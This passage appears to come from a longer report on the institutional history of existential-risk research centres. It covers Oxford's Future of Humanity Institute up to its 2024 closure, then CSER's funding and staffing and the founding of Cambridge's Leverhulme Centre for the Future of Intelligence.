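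Even with unrestricted money, the institute could pay people only through the faculty. Sandberg says much of the £13.3 million remained unspent because the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. At Oxford's pay rates and typical British overheads for 2025–26, the whole sum would pay for about 94 to 115 years of postdoctoral work. The faculty's limits therefore prevented much research that a donor had already agreed to fund.

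### The Research Scholars Programme

Many people applied to work at FHI, but the staff often found them too focused on one narrow topic. In 2018 the institute started the Research Scholars Programme, which brought promising young researchers to Oxford for two years. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt ran it. Scholars worked alongside experienced staff and had time to find a subject of their own.

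In May 2020, Open Philanthropy made two grants to FHI to hire more scholars. Its page on the award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives their total value as £1,298,023, then worth $1,586,224. A committee that advised Open Philanthropy on effective altruism grants reviewed the proposal, and the funder set the amount by combining the members' judgements. Open Philanthropy thought the advantages and drawbacks were much the same as when it had supported FHI in July 2018. The page gives no target for the number of scholars.

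At Oxford's 2025–26 rates for a grade 7 researcher, the grants would cover the salary, tax and pension of roughly ten to twelve scholars for two years each, or only four or five if they also had to cover full overheads. Pay was lower in 2020, so the grants would have paid for somewhat more then.

In late 2020, a hiring freeze stopped FHI from taking on new staff, including research scholars, so the institute had only a few months to use the grants for their stated purpose.

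Open Philanthropy also recommended $939,263 for doctoral positions. FHI's doctoral scholarships could go to students in almost any part of the university, and holders came from law, engineering, medicine and zoology. By contrast, Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire a senior researcher whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

Two of the research scholars helped Owain Evans, an AI researcher at FHI, produce a test of whether AI systems answer truthfully. According to Ough, major AI developers still used it in 2025. Another former scholar, Carla Cremer, told Ough that much of the institute's research was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She thought FHI was wrong to study AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, because the same institutions and incentives make all of them worse. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic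 Risk Institute, a think tank, said FHI had backed its public prominence with significant research, though he considered some of its picture of AI out of date.

### Short contracts and no teaching

FHI's researchers did not have to teach. As the institute's income grew, they also faced less pressure to publish in journals. Bostrom wanted to give gifted people as few distractions as possible, and held few meetings that were not about research.

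Most contracts lasted two or three years. One reason, according to Sandberg, was that it was "basically impossible" to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so the only way FHI could part with an unsuitable researcher was to let the contract run out. He estimates that perhaps 30% of those hired were offered an extension.

Fixed-term contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, because a poor choice would cost the institute two or three years of salary instead of a whole career's. They also left room for new subjects. When FHI lost interest in human enhancement around 2010, it had no permanent lecturer in the field to find work for.

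Sandberg adds that short contracts put off careerists and attracted people who loved the work. This is probably partly true, but short contracts would also have put off anyone who needed a secure income, however much they loved the work, and the employer would never have learned whom it had missed.

The institute's flexibility made its researchers' careers less secure. If Sandberg's estimate is right, about seven in ten had to find another job when their first contract ended. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg admits that the high turnover was "not great career-wise". Freedom from ordinary academic duties could also make the next university job harder to get, because departments that hire permanent lecturers usually look for teaching experience and journal articles. FHI placed more value on what Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, called "cool ideas that could improve the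 world". Some of these ideas stayed in private documents, which FHI's own staff raised as a problem in 2019.

For many former staff, jobs in AI companies, think tanks and government made up for the lack of academic posts. These organisations had begun to want people who understood AI risk or pandemics, partly because of FHI's own work. The same contracts would have been much riskier for staff in a field with no employers outside the university.

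The administrators had a harder time. They were also on university pay scales, and one Yale Law School graduate began as an unpaid intern doing office chores. Bostrom recalls that Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. He calls such efforts heroic. They also meant that FHI depended on a few people working more than anyone could sustain.

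A few senior researchers stayed much longer than the usual contract. Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler were still there when FHI closed. They and Bostrom gave the institute the stable core that slow projects needed. *Superintelligence* took about five years from first chapter to publication, longer than any new recruit could count on staying. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a very large sum. The rotating posts worked because experienced people were there to advise newcomers, and because the institute could replace each person who left.

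### Outgrowing the faculty

By the late 2010s FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, according to Ough, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. It wanted to recruit quickly, work with companies and organise conferences without waiting for permission. Bostrom thought the faculty had a completely different idea of hiring, in which it would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace that person 40 years later with another specialist in the same subject. This is a caricature, but a faculty does have to find teachers for established courses year after year, while FHI changed topics whenever it found a more important one.

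Even a small grant could create a lot of administrative work. After both the funder and the university had approved one, FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before the faculty released the money into the institute's account. An administrator jokingly proposed calling that amount of work "the Oxford". At three minutes per email, it would take about two working days. That much work would be tolerable for a very large grant but absurd for a small one, and the delay could do more harm than the lost hours.

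During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a forecasting project that served officials in several countries and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have given warning of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered the money. But the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit needed to hire software engineers from outside, and the expansion never happened.

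Nobody can tell whether better forecasts would have changed what governments did. Kulveit told Ough that the university processed grants too slowly for a crisis of this kind, and worried that it would also be too slow for other dangers FHI studied. If so, a university is poorly suited to the part of the work that has to happen during an emergency.

### The freeze

Several former staff told Ough that relations had worsened after a new chair took over the faculty in 2018. In 2019, FHI's researchers listed possible threats to the institute's survival. Many named administrative trouble, and some mentioned a hiring freeze.

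The freeze began in 2020 and covered fundraising and recruitment. According to Sandberg and to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the faculty imposed it, while Ough attributes it to the university. FHI negotiated occasional exceptions.

Short contracts made the freeze far more damaging. For example, an institute with 30 researchers on three-year contracts might have ten contracts end each year. If it extends three and a freeze stops it from filling the other seven places, it has 23 researchers after one year, 16 after two and 9 after three. A department of permanent lecturers would lose only the few who retired or resigned. FHI could shrink without the faculty dismissing anyone, and Sandberg says the loss of junior researchers was especially severe.

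FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor, its chief executive, to give the institute more independence. According to FHI staff, the university reacted badly. A donor's threat to stop giving carries little weight with a faculty that has already told the institute to stop raising money.

In 2021 FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The same year FHI moved to Trajan House, an office building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. The move put FHI's staff among people who shared their interests but took them further from the philosophers whose goodwill they needed.

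Singh left in June 2022. By then FHI had shrunk to the size it was when she arrived in 2017. The faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator to replace her, but for a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its website. Some staff hoped for money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but his business collapsed before the end of the year.

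In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an email he had written in 1996, which contained a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. A critic had found it and was about to make it public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for FHI. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says that when he later asked, the university told him the email had played no part in the decision to close FHI. The email did not cause the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier, but it damaged FHI's reputation further and left the institute without its director for about seven months when it was already in danger.

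### Attempts to move, and the closure

Senior staff considered several solutions. Bostrom could have kept control of the research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing. Staff also talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, but that plan failed. Ough reports that some of them suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of blocking it, but he does not confirm this.

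FHI could also have left the university, as the AI governance team had done, but staff were reluctant because they valued the connection with Oxford. Price and Rees had wanted Cambridge's name to make neglected subjects respectable, and FHI's researchers had good reason to value Oxford's name for the same reason. By 2021, though, the subject had gained enough standing for the governance team to do well without Oxford's name. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020, when the new rules began to accumulate.

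In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to ask for his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its remaining staff and friends held a wake in an Oxford pub.

Most of the senior researchers stayed in the field. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, which had paid for FHI's first years under the school's earlier name, and later joined a non-profit called Forethought. Sandberg went to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, an academic research institute that is not part of a university. Bostrom said he had had enough of academia.

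### Explanations for the closure

In its closing statement, FHI blames "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg writes, more strongly, of "gradual suffocation". Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the freeze and the other restrictions were a deliberate attempt to throttle the institute. The restrictions were real and had severe effects, but the evidence about motive is much weaker because it consists of what one side of a quarrel believed about the other.

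In its statement, the university said it decided to close FHI after one of its regular reviews of how it organises research. It acknowledged the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. The statement did not specify what was wrong with the existing arrangement. According to Bostrom, the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

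Sandberg gives this explanation some support in his own report, where he writes that the faculty's limited capacity for hiring left much of the 2018 grant unspent. A small office that normally deals with philosophers could easily struggle with 40 staff, visitors, interns and projects in several sciences. The explanation is more convincing for 2020 than for 2024, when FHI had far fewer people to manage. Open Philanthropy was also willing to help, recommending $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses, paid through a charity outside the university.

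Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely different staff. Ough considers it a replacement for FHI. The lab may have been easier to run, but the faculty evidently had room for research on the future of AI. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied related questions there in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI. Both facts suggest that the faculty objected more to how FHI worked than to what it studied.

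Some former staff lay much of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator who left to become the first executive director of the Cambridge centre, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He worked at FHI well before the freeze, so the trouble began before the faculty chair arrived in 2018. Many of the offences were petty. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. None of this would justify closing an institute, but it would make busy administrators less inclined to do it favours.

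Cotton-Barratt made a more serious criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and communicated too little. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university, and that this had hurt FHI. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom considered the letter well meant but said it had set the institute back by about a year. It came after the freeze, so it can't have started the trouble, but it is valuable evidence because Cotton-Barratt admired FHI and wanted it to survive.

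Sandberg accepts a good part of this. In a section on FHI's failures, he says it did not invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would sound to others at Oxford. He also thinks the institute kept its informal habits for too long as it grew. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he compares Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where odd fish can shelter, and says FHI grew too big for its hole and upset its neighbours by making the hole larger.

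Sandberg's explanation fits the evidence better than persecution or misconduct alone. FHI's freedom depended on a faculty that gained little from it. FHI's researchers did not teach, many worked outside philosophy, and their grants made extra work for the faculty's administrators. FHI already had money it could not spend, so another large gift would not have solved this. It needed a firm agreement with the faculty on hiring and administration, and the best time to ask for one was in 2018, before it accepted £13.3 million.

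## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge

CSER, FHI's counterpart at Cambridge, had famous supporters before it had a grant or researchers, whereas FHI had a grant before it had researchers. CSER's founders announced it in November 2012, and its first postdoc arrived in September 2015. In the meantime, a few private gifts paid for a part-time manager, lectures, workshops and work on grant applications. The centre is still open in 2026 and now runs a master's course, but it continues to advertise fixed-term posts.

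### The founders' contributions

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn and asked what he was working on. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die from an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. Price did not share this estimate, and he adds that Tallinn was not always so pessimistic. But Price was impressed that someone who had spent his career in software took the danger so seriously and was giving up time to reduce it.

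Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College, who had been warning about dangerous technologies for years. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles, so he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. By the spring of 2012 the three were discussing a centre.

Price's main contribution was to connect people who would not otherwise have met. He also held a permanent chair, which meant he could later lead a grant application. Rees brought standing as a former president of the Royal Society and author of *Our Final Century* (2003), a book about threats to civilisation. Tallinn provided the first funding.

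Tallinn worried most about AI, while Rees wrote mainly about biotechnology. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that engineered bacteria frightened him far more than AI, which he found rather far-fetched. A centre for existential risk in general could include all of them without first settling who was right, but it would still have to choose among these dangers once it had money for only a few researchers.

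### An announcement before a centre

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had come together to propose a new centre. It was still only a proposal, with no premises or long-term funding, though well-known academics were already signing up as advisers. Price said Cambridge could give the subject the prominence and respectability it deserved, which was the plan he and Rees had discussed that spring.

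Some press reports omitted the qualification. Business Insider's *Cambridge University To Study Possibility That Technology Could Ultimately Destroy Human civilisation* described a new research centre that would analyse the risks of biotechnology, AI, nanotechnology, nuclear war and climate change, although the organisation had no researcher. Two months later, Price's article in *The New York Times* still described him as a co-founder of "the project to establish" the centre.

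In September 2013, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* described the centre more exactly, as "a loose coalition of scholars". Rees said that the project was "still embryonic" and that its founders were looking for funds from various sources. He hoped to announce major funding later that year, but the first large research grant began two years later.

At this stage CSER resembled the ten concerned professors in the earlier illustration, except that the people involved were better known. It had a great deal of expert attention but almost no research capacity. This is also why sources disagree about its age. The New Republic's *Apocalypse Soon* dates the launch to 2012, when the founders announced it, whereas the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)*, a 2024 job advert, says 2015, when research staff arrived.

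### The advisers and the host

Some members of the advisory board mainly lent their names. Hawking was probably the most famous living scientist, and *The Independent* based its headline on his presence. Early lists of members also included the geneticist George Church, the philosopher David Chalmers and Robert May, a former chief scientist to the British government.

A few advisers in Cambridge also took part in the research. The economist Partha Dasgupta joined the centre's first big grant application and proposed a project on how to evaluate extreme risks. The conservation scientist William Sutherland proposed one on horizon-scanning, the systematic search for developments that may become important, and Robert Doubleday of the university's Centre for Science and Policy proposed one on responsible innovation. These projects needed postdocs to do the daily work, but in 2013 the centre could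 not yet afford any.

CSER also needed a home inside the university, and in 2013 Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host it and give it logistical support. In October 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) still described CSER as an interdisciplinary initiative within CRASSH, not as a separate department.

CRASSH was a more natural host for CSER than a single faculty because it existed to bring disciplines together. FHI, by contrast, had found it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from outside philosophy. But CRASSH did not cover biology or computer science, so CSER had to reach those subjects through its advisers and partnerships with other parts of the university.

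### What the seed money bought

CSER thanked Tallinn for a generous seed donation but did not publish the sum. The gift paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach, and staff time for fundraising and grant-writing, but not for a research team.

The staff time came largely from Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was working at FHI when Price approached the institute about joint grant applications, soon after the announcement. In 2013 he became CSER's acting manager, a role expected to last six to twelve months. Part of Tallinn's gift went to FHI to buy out some of his hours, and FHI used it to hire part-time staff who took over some of his work. CSER did not say what fraction of his week it had bought. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a policy brief from these years by Beckstead, Bostrom and colleagues, lists him under both institutions.

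For a new centre, borrowing an experienced manager had clear advantages over hiring one. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the subject and its small community, and he could start before CSER had enough money to offer anyone a secure job. FHI gave up some administrative capacity in return for a potential partner, and it considered establishing the Cambridge centre to be of the highest priority.

CSER later announced two more sponsors, whose gifts would fund the same kinds of work as the seed money for another year. One, Matt Wage, worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. The other, Victoria Elenowitz, ran a New York angel fund, which invests in young companies, and had previously worked with Cambridge's development office. CSER did not publish the size of these gifts either.

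### Two applications that failed late

CSER first applied for a large grant in January 2013, two months after the announcement. It applied with FHI to the European Research Council (ERC), which distributes the European Union's money for frontier research. The grant would have funded a five-year research programme, "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Price, Rees, Dasgupta and Bostrom as the investigators.

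The application passed the first two rounds, and CSER expected a final decision at the end of the year. CSER planned to hire a full research team the following spring if the application succeeded. According to CSER, reviewers ranked the proposal highly but did not select it in the final round. An application that autumn to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, had the same result.

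The applicants had always considered the ERC bid a long shot, because they were asking for a lot of money for work outside the traditional disciplines. This is weak support for Currie's argument that reviewers prefer questions their own community already accepts. Only the applicants have described the rankings, and strong proposals in ordinary subjects also fail in the last round when there isn't enough money to fund them all. A few years later, the ERC also gave FHI €2 million for research on decisions under extreme uncertainty, so it was willing to fund at least some closely related work.

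The failed proposals were still useful. To write them, the founders had to turn a general worry into a research plan, and they could send revised versions to private foundations. The writing took many months, which no research grant would have covered. Without the seed money, CSER might have had nothing ready when a more sympathetic funder appeared.

### The first researchers

By March 2015 the centre could finally recruit, and it advertised up to four full-time postdoctoral posts on a project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" (CSER, 2015). In a notice to potential applicants, Ó hÉigeartaigh credited recent success in grant-writing and fundraising but did not name the funders. The project was due to last two years, according to PhilJobs' *Postdoctoral researcher*, an advert for one of the posts.

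CSER had three projects ready, in the areas that Dasgupta, Sutherland and Doubleday had offered. It also invited candidates to propose their own in up to 1,500 words, partly because it did not yet know which disciplines would produce good candidates. Rees helped with the search by writing to Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, which passed the vacancies on to its readers.

The Centre made three appointments in this round. Shahar Avin, who had a background in the philosophy of science, came from Google in September 2015. Yang Liu, a specialist in decision theory, arrived from Columbia University the next month. Bonnie Wintle, who worked on forecasting and biosecurity, was to follow in February 2016.

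The centre's management also became more solid. Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI to become full-time executive director, and CSER began funding half of Price's time as academic director, while the philosophy faculty kept the other half.

### The Templeton award

According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the foundation awarded the larger grant, $2,744,668, for a project running from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, with Price as director. That comes to about $915,000 a year. The foundation filed the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes", which suggests that the subject did not fit neatly into its main programmes.

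If a pound was then worth about $1.50, the award was £1.83 million. At the full cost used in the earlier illustration, that would pay for four or five postdocs for three years, though it would have paid for somewhat more in 2015, when costs were lower. The award was less than a fifth of the £13.3 million that FHI received in 2018.

Price says the project had five subprojects. In October, CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) advertised jobs on three of them:

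- **Evaluation of extreme technological risk** asked how far cost-benefit analysis can deal with tiny probabilities of enormous losses, and how much weight future generations should have.
- **Extreme risk and the culture of science** examined whether scientists' habits make them slow to notice such risks. It was Price's own interest, and in 2017 it led to a workshop at Trinity College where researchers from controversial fields described their experiences.
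- **Responsible innovation and extreme technological risk** looked for ways to make inventors more aware of danger without discouraging useful inventions.

Horizon-scanning was probably the fourth, because Sutherland was an adviser on the project and the foundation lists two horizon-scanning studies among its results. The adverts do not identify the fifth.

The fourth job was for an academic project manager, who would coordinate the research, deal with funders and policymakers, and help raise the next grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh considered this role the centre's biggest bottleneck. New staff were to start in January 2016 or as soon as possible afterwards, so they would have at most 33 months before the grant ended.

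By August 2016 CSER had grown from one researcher to eight within a year, as Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). The new researchers included SJ Beard, who worked on population ethics; Julius Weitzdörfer, a lawyer; and Catherine Rhodes, who combined research on biotechnology governance with project management. Tatsuya Amano was about to join to study environmental catastrophes. Currie, who held the post on the culture of science, complained that the grant system discourages unusual research while working at a centre funded by a grant, from a funder willing to make one of the glaring exceptions he mentioned.

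CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* describes the project as a test of the hypothesis that people who study these risks together in one centre will find things they would otherwise miss. Advocates for an institute had argued this part of their case least. The project's publications show that the centre could bring together philosophers, biologists and policy specialists, but not that the same people would have done worse in separate departments. Showing that would require a comparison with similar researchers who had stayed in their departments.

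Some of the publications also look like ordinary work in their authors' home disciplines. The Templeton World Charity Foundation lists papers on AI and on estimating the likelihood of existential hazards, but also one on the role of narrative in reconstructing the past and others on whether a person can assign a probability to a choice while still making it. Such papers may help indirectly with the study of existential risk. They would also have helped their authors find their next jobs, which mattered to anyone whose contract ended in 2018.

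### Was early fame worth it?

CSER's founders used their reputations to publicise the centre before they looked for large sums. Rees told *The Independent* that the response had been "remarkably wide, and remarkably positive". The publicity helped to attract advisers, who gave the centre projects, potential supervisors and a well-known economist for its ERC application. It probably also helped with recruitment, since candidates could see that leading scientists supported a new centre in an unfamiliar field.

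It is much harder to show that fame brought in the money. The ERC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council turned CSER down even though they knew who its supporters were. The Templeton foundation does not explain on its grant page why it funded the centre. By then CSER had a manager and two years of practice at writing proposals, either of which may have mattered more than Hawking's name. A famous supporter was not essential, since FHI won its first grant when Bostrom was a little-known philosopher.

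The early announcement also caused problems. Readers reasonably expected a working centre, and by the following summer people were asking what had happened to it. Ó hÉigeartaigh had to spend part of his limited time on newsletters, media work and explanations. The founders were also risking the reputations they hoped to use. If every application had failed, they would have been left with a much-publicised centre and no research, which might have made the subject look less serious than before.

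Reputation also affected what the centre studied. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2016 that CSER's first successful grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of its initial "reputational resources" and leadership. He wanted later grants to pay for more scientists and technologists. A centre led by a philosopher and hosted by CRASSH could most easily persuade funders to pay for philosophy, even though its founders had talked about AI and engineered bacteria.

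The strategy was probably sensible for these founders. They could attract attention at almost no cost, and the seed gift kept the project going through two rejections. It would be a poor model for less eminent academics, who could make the same announcement and get no headlines or advisers.

### When the first grant ended

In the 2016 update, CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that without new grants the centre's overall funding would end in September 2018. He intended to spend the next two years looking for money that would last beyond that date instead of continuing to expand.

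He also said that most of CSER's grants did not allow it to hire people for communications, fundraising or administration, so the centre had far more researchers than staff to support them. He valued unrestricted money highly because it could pay for these jobs, for a workshop at short notice or for a promising doctoral student.

CSER survived the end of the grant. In 2019 it advertised a postdoctoral post with four years of funding, *Research Associate in Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk*. In 2020 the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* announced that the centre had recruited for three positions on a second Templeton project, "A Science of Global Risk". The foundation was evidently satisfied enough with the first project to pay for another.

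Other donors supported particular pieces of work. In *CCCR 2016*, the programme of a conference on catastrophic risk, CSER thanks the Future of Life Institute and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation as well as Templeton. By June 2022 the centre had also received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment pays for a research post on global systemic and environmental risk, according to a University of Cambridge advert.

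The largest recent sum with a published figure is $1 million, which the Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2023. The institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) says that the institute's support over the previous year had let CSER fund a director for five years, and that the centre could not otherwise have recruited one of the same calibre. The page seems to be the grantee's own account, but the claim is plausible because project grants rarely pay for a director.

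| Source | Date | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | By 2013 | Not published by CSER | Setting up the centre |
| Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz | After the ERC decision | Not published by CSER | A further year of the same work |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | 2015–2018 | $2,744,668 | Managing Extreme Technological Risk |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | Staff recruited by 2020 | Not given in CSER's report | A Science of Global Risk |
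| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By June 2022 | Over $200,000 | Support for the centre |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2023 | $1,000,000 | Support for the centre and its director |
| Grantham Foundation | Not given in the advert | Not given in the advert | A research post |

The list is incomplete, so the known sums do not add up to CSER's income. But it shows that the centre has replaced one funder with several. That makes a sudden closure less likely than in 2016, when the centre's future depended on what happened by September 2018. Having several funders also means more grant applications, and each donor can decide separately to stop funding the centre.

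### Teaching as a route to permanence

CSER has since started teaching, which FHI avoided. Its master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, had a first start date of 1 October 2025 and takes 9 months full time or 21 months part time. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, a newer body that now includes CSER, hosts the degree. There is also a doctoral programme on global risk, whose students can draw on supervisors from many disciplines, according to the university.

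CSER has been unusually explicit about the connection between the course and its own survival. In November 2024, it offered a one-year post in *Director (Fixed term)*, saying the interim arrangement would give it time to argue for a permanent directorship, which depended on the success of the MPhil. The new director would also have to raise funds and secure the centre's "longevity" within the university.

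A degree can sustain academic posts because students pay fees every year and somebody has to teach them. This gives a university a reason to keep a lectureship after a donor has lost interest, which philanthropic grants do not. The course also trains people who may later work in the field, as the early fellowships at Oxford did.

CSER hopes that teaching will give it the security of an ordinary department, but teaching also takes time away from research. The University of Cambridge promises each student 10 hours of individual supervision, and the course includes at least 48 hours of seminars. If there were 20 students, a number chosen only for illustration, supervision alone would take 200 hours, or more than five full-time weeks, not counting seminar preparation or marking.

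So far the security is only partial. In early 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised for another member of staff to teach on the MPhil, which the advert, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, already described as popular. Funds for the post were available "for 3 years in the first instance", although its title suggests a conventional academic career. The table shows how long the centre has been able to promise money for its posts.

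| Post | Date | Funding offered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four postdocs | March 2015 | A two-year project |
| Three postdocs and a project manager | October 2015 | A three-year project, already under way |
| Research associate in global justice | 2019 | Four years |
| Director | July 2023 | Five years |
| Director | November 2024 | One year in the first instance |
| Assistant professor | Early 2026 | Three years in the first instance |

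None of these posts was permanent when CSER filled or advertised it. The assistant professorship may still offer better prospects than a postdoc on a single project, because the course will still need teachers after three years if it does well. The phrase "in the first instance" means that renewal is possible but not guaranteed.

### The centre in 2026

Matthew Connelly took up CSER's five-year directorship in July 2023, but by November 2024 he was leaving for Columbia University, where he had become vice dean for AI initiatives. He stayed on CSER's advisory board. His successor, S. M. Amadae, joined in March 2025. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, she is a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and AI.

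The advert for Amadae's post allowed for a secondment, in which an employer lends a member of staff to another institution. This suits a centre that can promise only a year, because a senior academic can accept without giving up a permanent job. The short term also limits the choice to people who already have a permanent job or are willing to take a considerable risk. Amadae was still director in May 2026, well after the first year had ended, when the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* announced CSER's free online course and textbook on nuclear weapons.

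CSER's public pages and job adverts do not give its current staff in full-time equivalents, its yearly income or the proportion of its posts that are permanent. An undated membership list, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, includes a deputy director, an assistant professor of health security, several research associates and at least one affiliate, so counting the names would not show how many people the centre pays or for how many hours. The 2026 advert mentions "several recent appointments" without giving a number.

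The same list shows that at least one early recruit, Beard, stayed on after the Templeton project. Beard had arrived by 2016 to work on population ethics and is listed as academic programme manager. Currie had left for his lectureship at Exeter. Price led, until 2021, the AI centre that grew out of CSER, and later took an emeritus post at the University of Bonn. Ó hÉigeartaigh remained at Cambridge as director of a programme on AI and its governance, according to AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*.

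These careers suggest that academics can spend a few years at CSER without harming their prospects, but there are only a handful of them, and Price had a chair before the centre existed. Postdocs whose contracts ended without another offer are the most likely to have struggled and the least likely to appear on an institution's web pages. Judging fairly would require tracking everyone the centre has hired since 2015.

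## The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

In December 2015, three months after CSER's first postdoc arrived, Cambridge won £10 million for a second centre. The money came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects, and was more than five times the size of CSER's first Templeton grant. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in October 2016 to study artificial intelligence, including its benefits, with Price as academic director. Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at CSER, and Price called the new centre "a sort of spinoff" in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

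### A grant, not an endowment

The centre's £10 million was a grant, although some reference works list it as an endowment. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, describes the core funding as "a 10-year £10 million grant". The Leverhulme Trust (2016) likewise announced that each of its new research centres would receive up to £10 million over 10 years. CFI could therefore spend about £1 million a year for 10 years. A £10 million endowment with a 4% annual draw would have provided only £400,000 a year, but indefinitely. Paying £1 million a year at that rate would have required an endowment of £25 million.

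The Trust's own income is permanent. According to the Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees' Annual Report* (2021), Lord Leverhulme, who died in 1925, left the Trust shares in his company, Lever Brothers, which later became part of Unilever. He wanted the income to support certain trade charities and scholarships for research and education, and let the trustees decide which research to fund. The trustees could fund CFI without believing that AI threatened human survival, but they had to prefer it to proposals on entirely different subjects.

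### The competition

The Leverhulme Trust announced the competition in December 2014. According to its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), it wanted original research and bold, "disruptive" thinking on a topic that mattered to contemporary societies. Applicants had to draw on several disciplines and show that their centre could become internationally recognised. The Trust would accept somewhat higher risk than usual. Each British university could lead only one bid.

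Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a university research officer, describes the effect of this limit at the officer's university, which received ten internal proposals and had to reject nine. A panel from several faculties struggled to compare the proposals, partly because the Trust's guidelines were so brief. The officer understood the guidelines to mean that a centre must have no equivalent anywhere in the world but still have realistic plans. When the officer phoned to ask what "disruptive thinking" meant, the Trust's staff were surprised that anyone needed to ask.

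Cambridge also had to choose a single bid. Three years after the headlines about a "Terminator centre", it chose one on the future of AI, which is good evidence that the subject had become respectable there. The other three first-round winners were a forensic science centre at Dundee, one for designing materials at Liverpool and one for reducing climate change at Sheffield.

Currie argued that reviewers prefer safe questions from established fields. The Leverhulme competition was an exception because the Trust asked for the opposite, but it still gave the money to people who already knew how to write a large proposal. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked on two failed applications for CSER. They also had support from CSER's host, CRASSH, and Price considered that support essential to the new bid.

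### What the money could pay for

The Trust pays for research but leaves much of the related cost to universities. In 2016, applicants for its ordinary project grants could request funding for research assistants and replacement teaching, but not for their own salaries, according to Bournemouth University's *The Leverhulme Trust project grant advice* (2016). The Trust's Major Research Fellowships do not cover overheads or an institution's core funding, according to Grantable's *Leverhulme Trust*.

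The Trust's research centres seem to work in much the same way. The best description is the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026), written for staff who hope to enter the next competition. Glasgow based it on previous rounds, so the details may differ from Cambridge's terms in 2015. Glasgow expects the Trust to pay for teaching replacement for a centre's leaders, at up to 0.33 FTE for three years. If a director spent a third of each week on the centre for ten years, the Trust would cover one of the 3.3 years of full-time work and the university the other 2.3. Academics who join the research without leading any part of it would get no teaching replacement.

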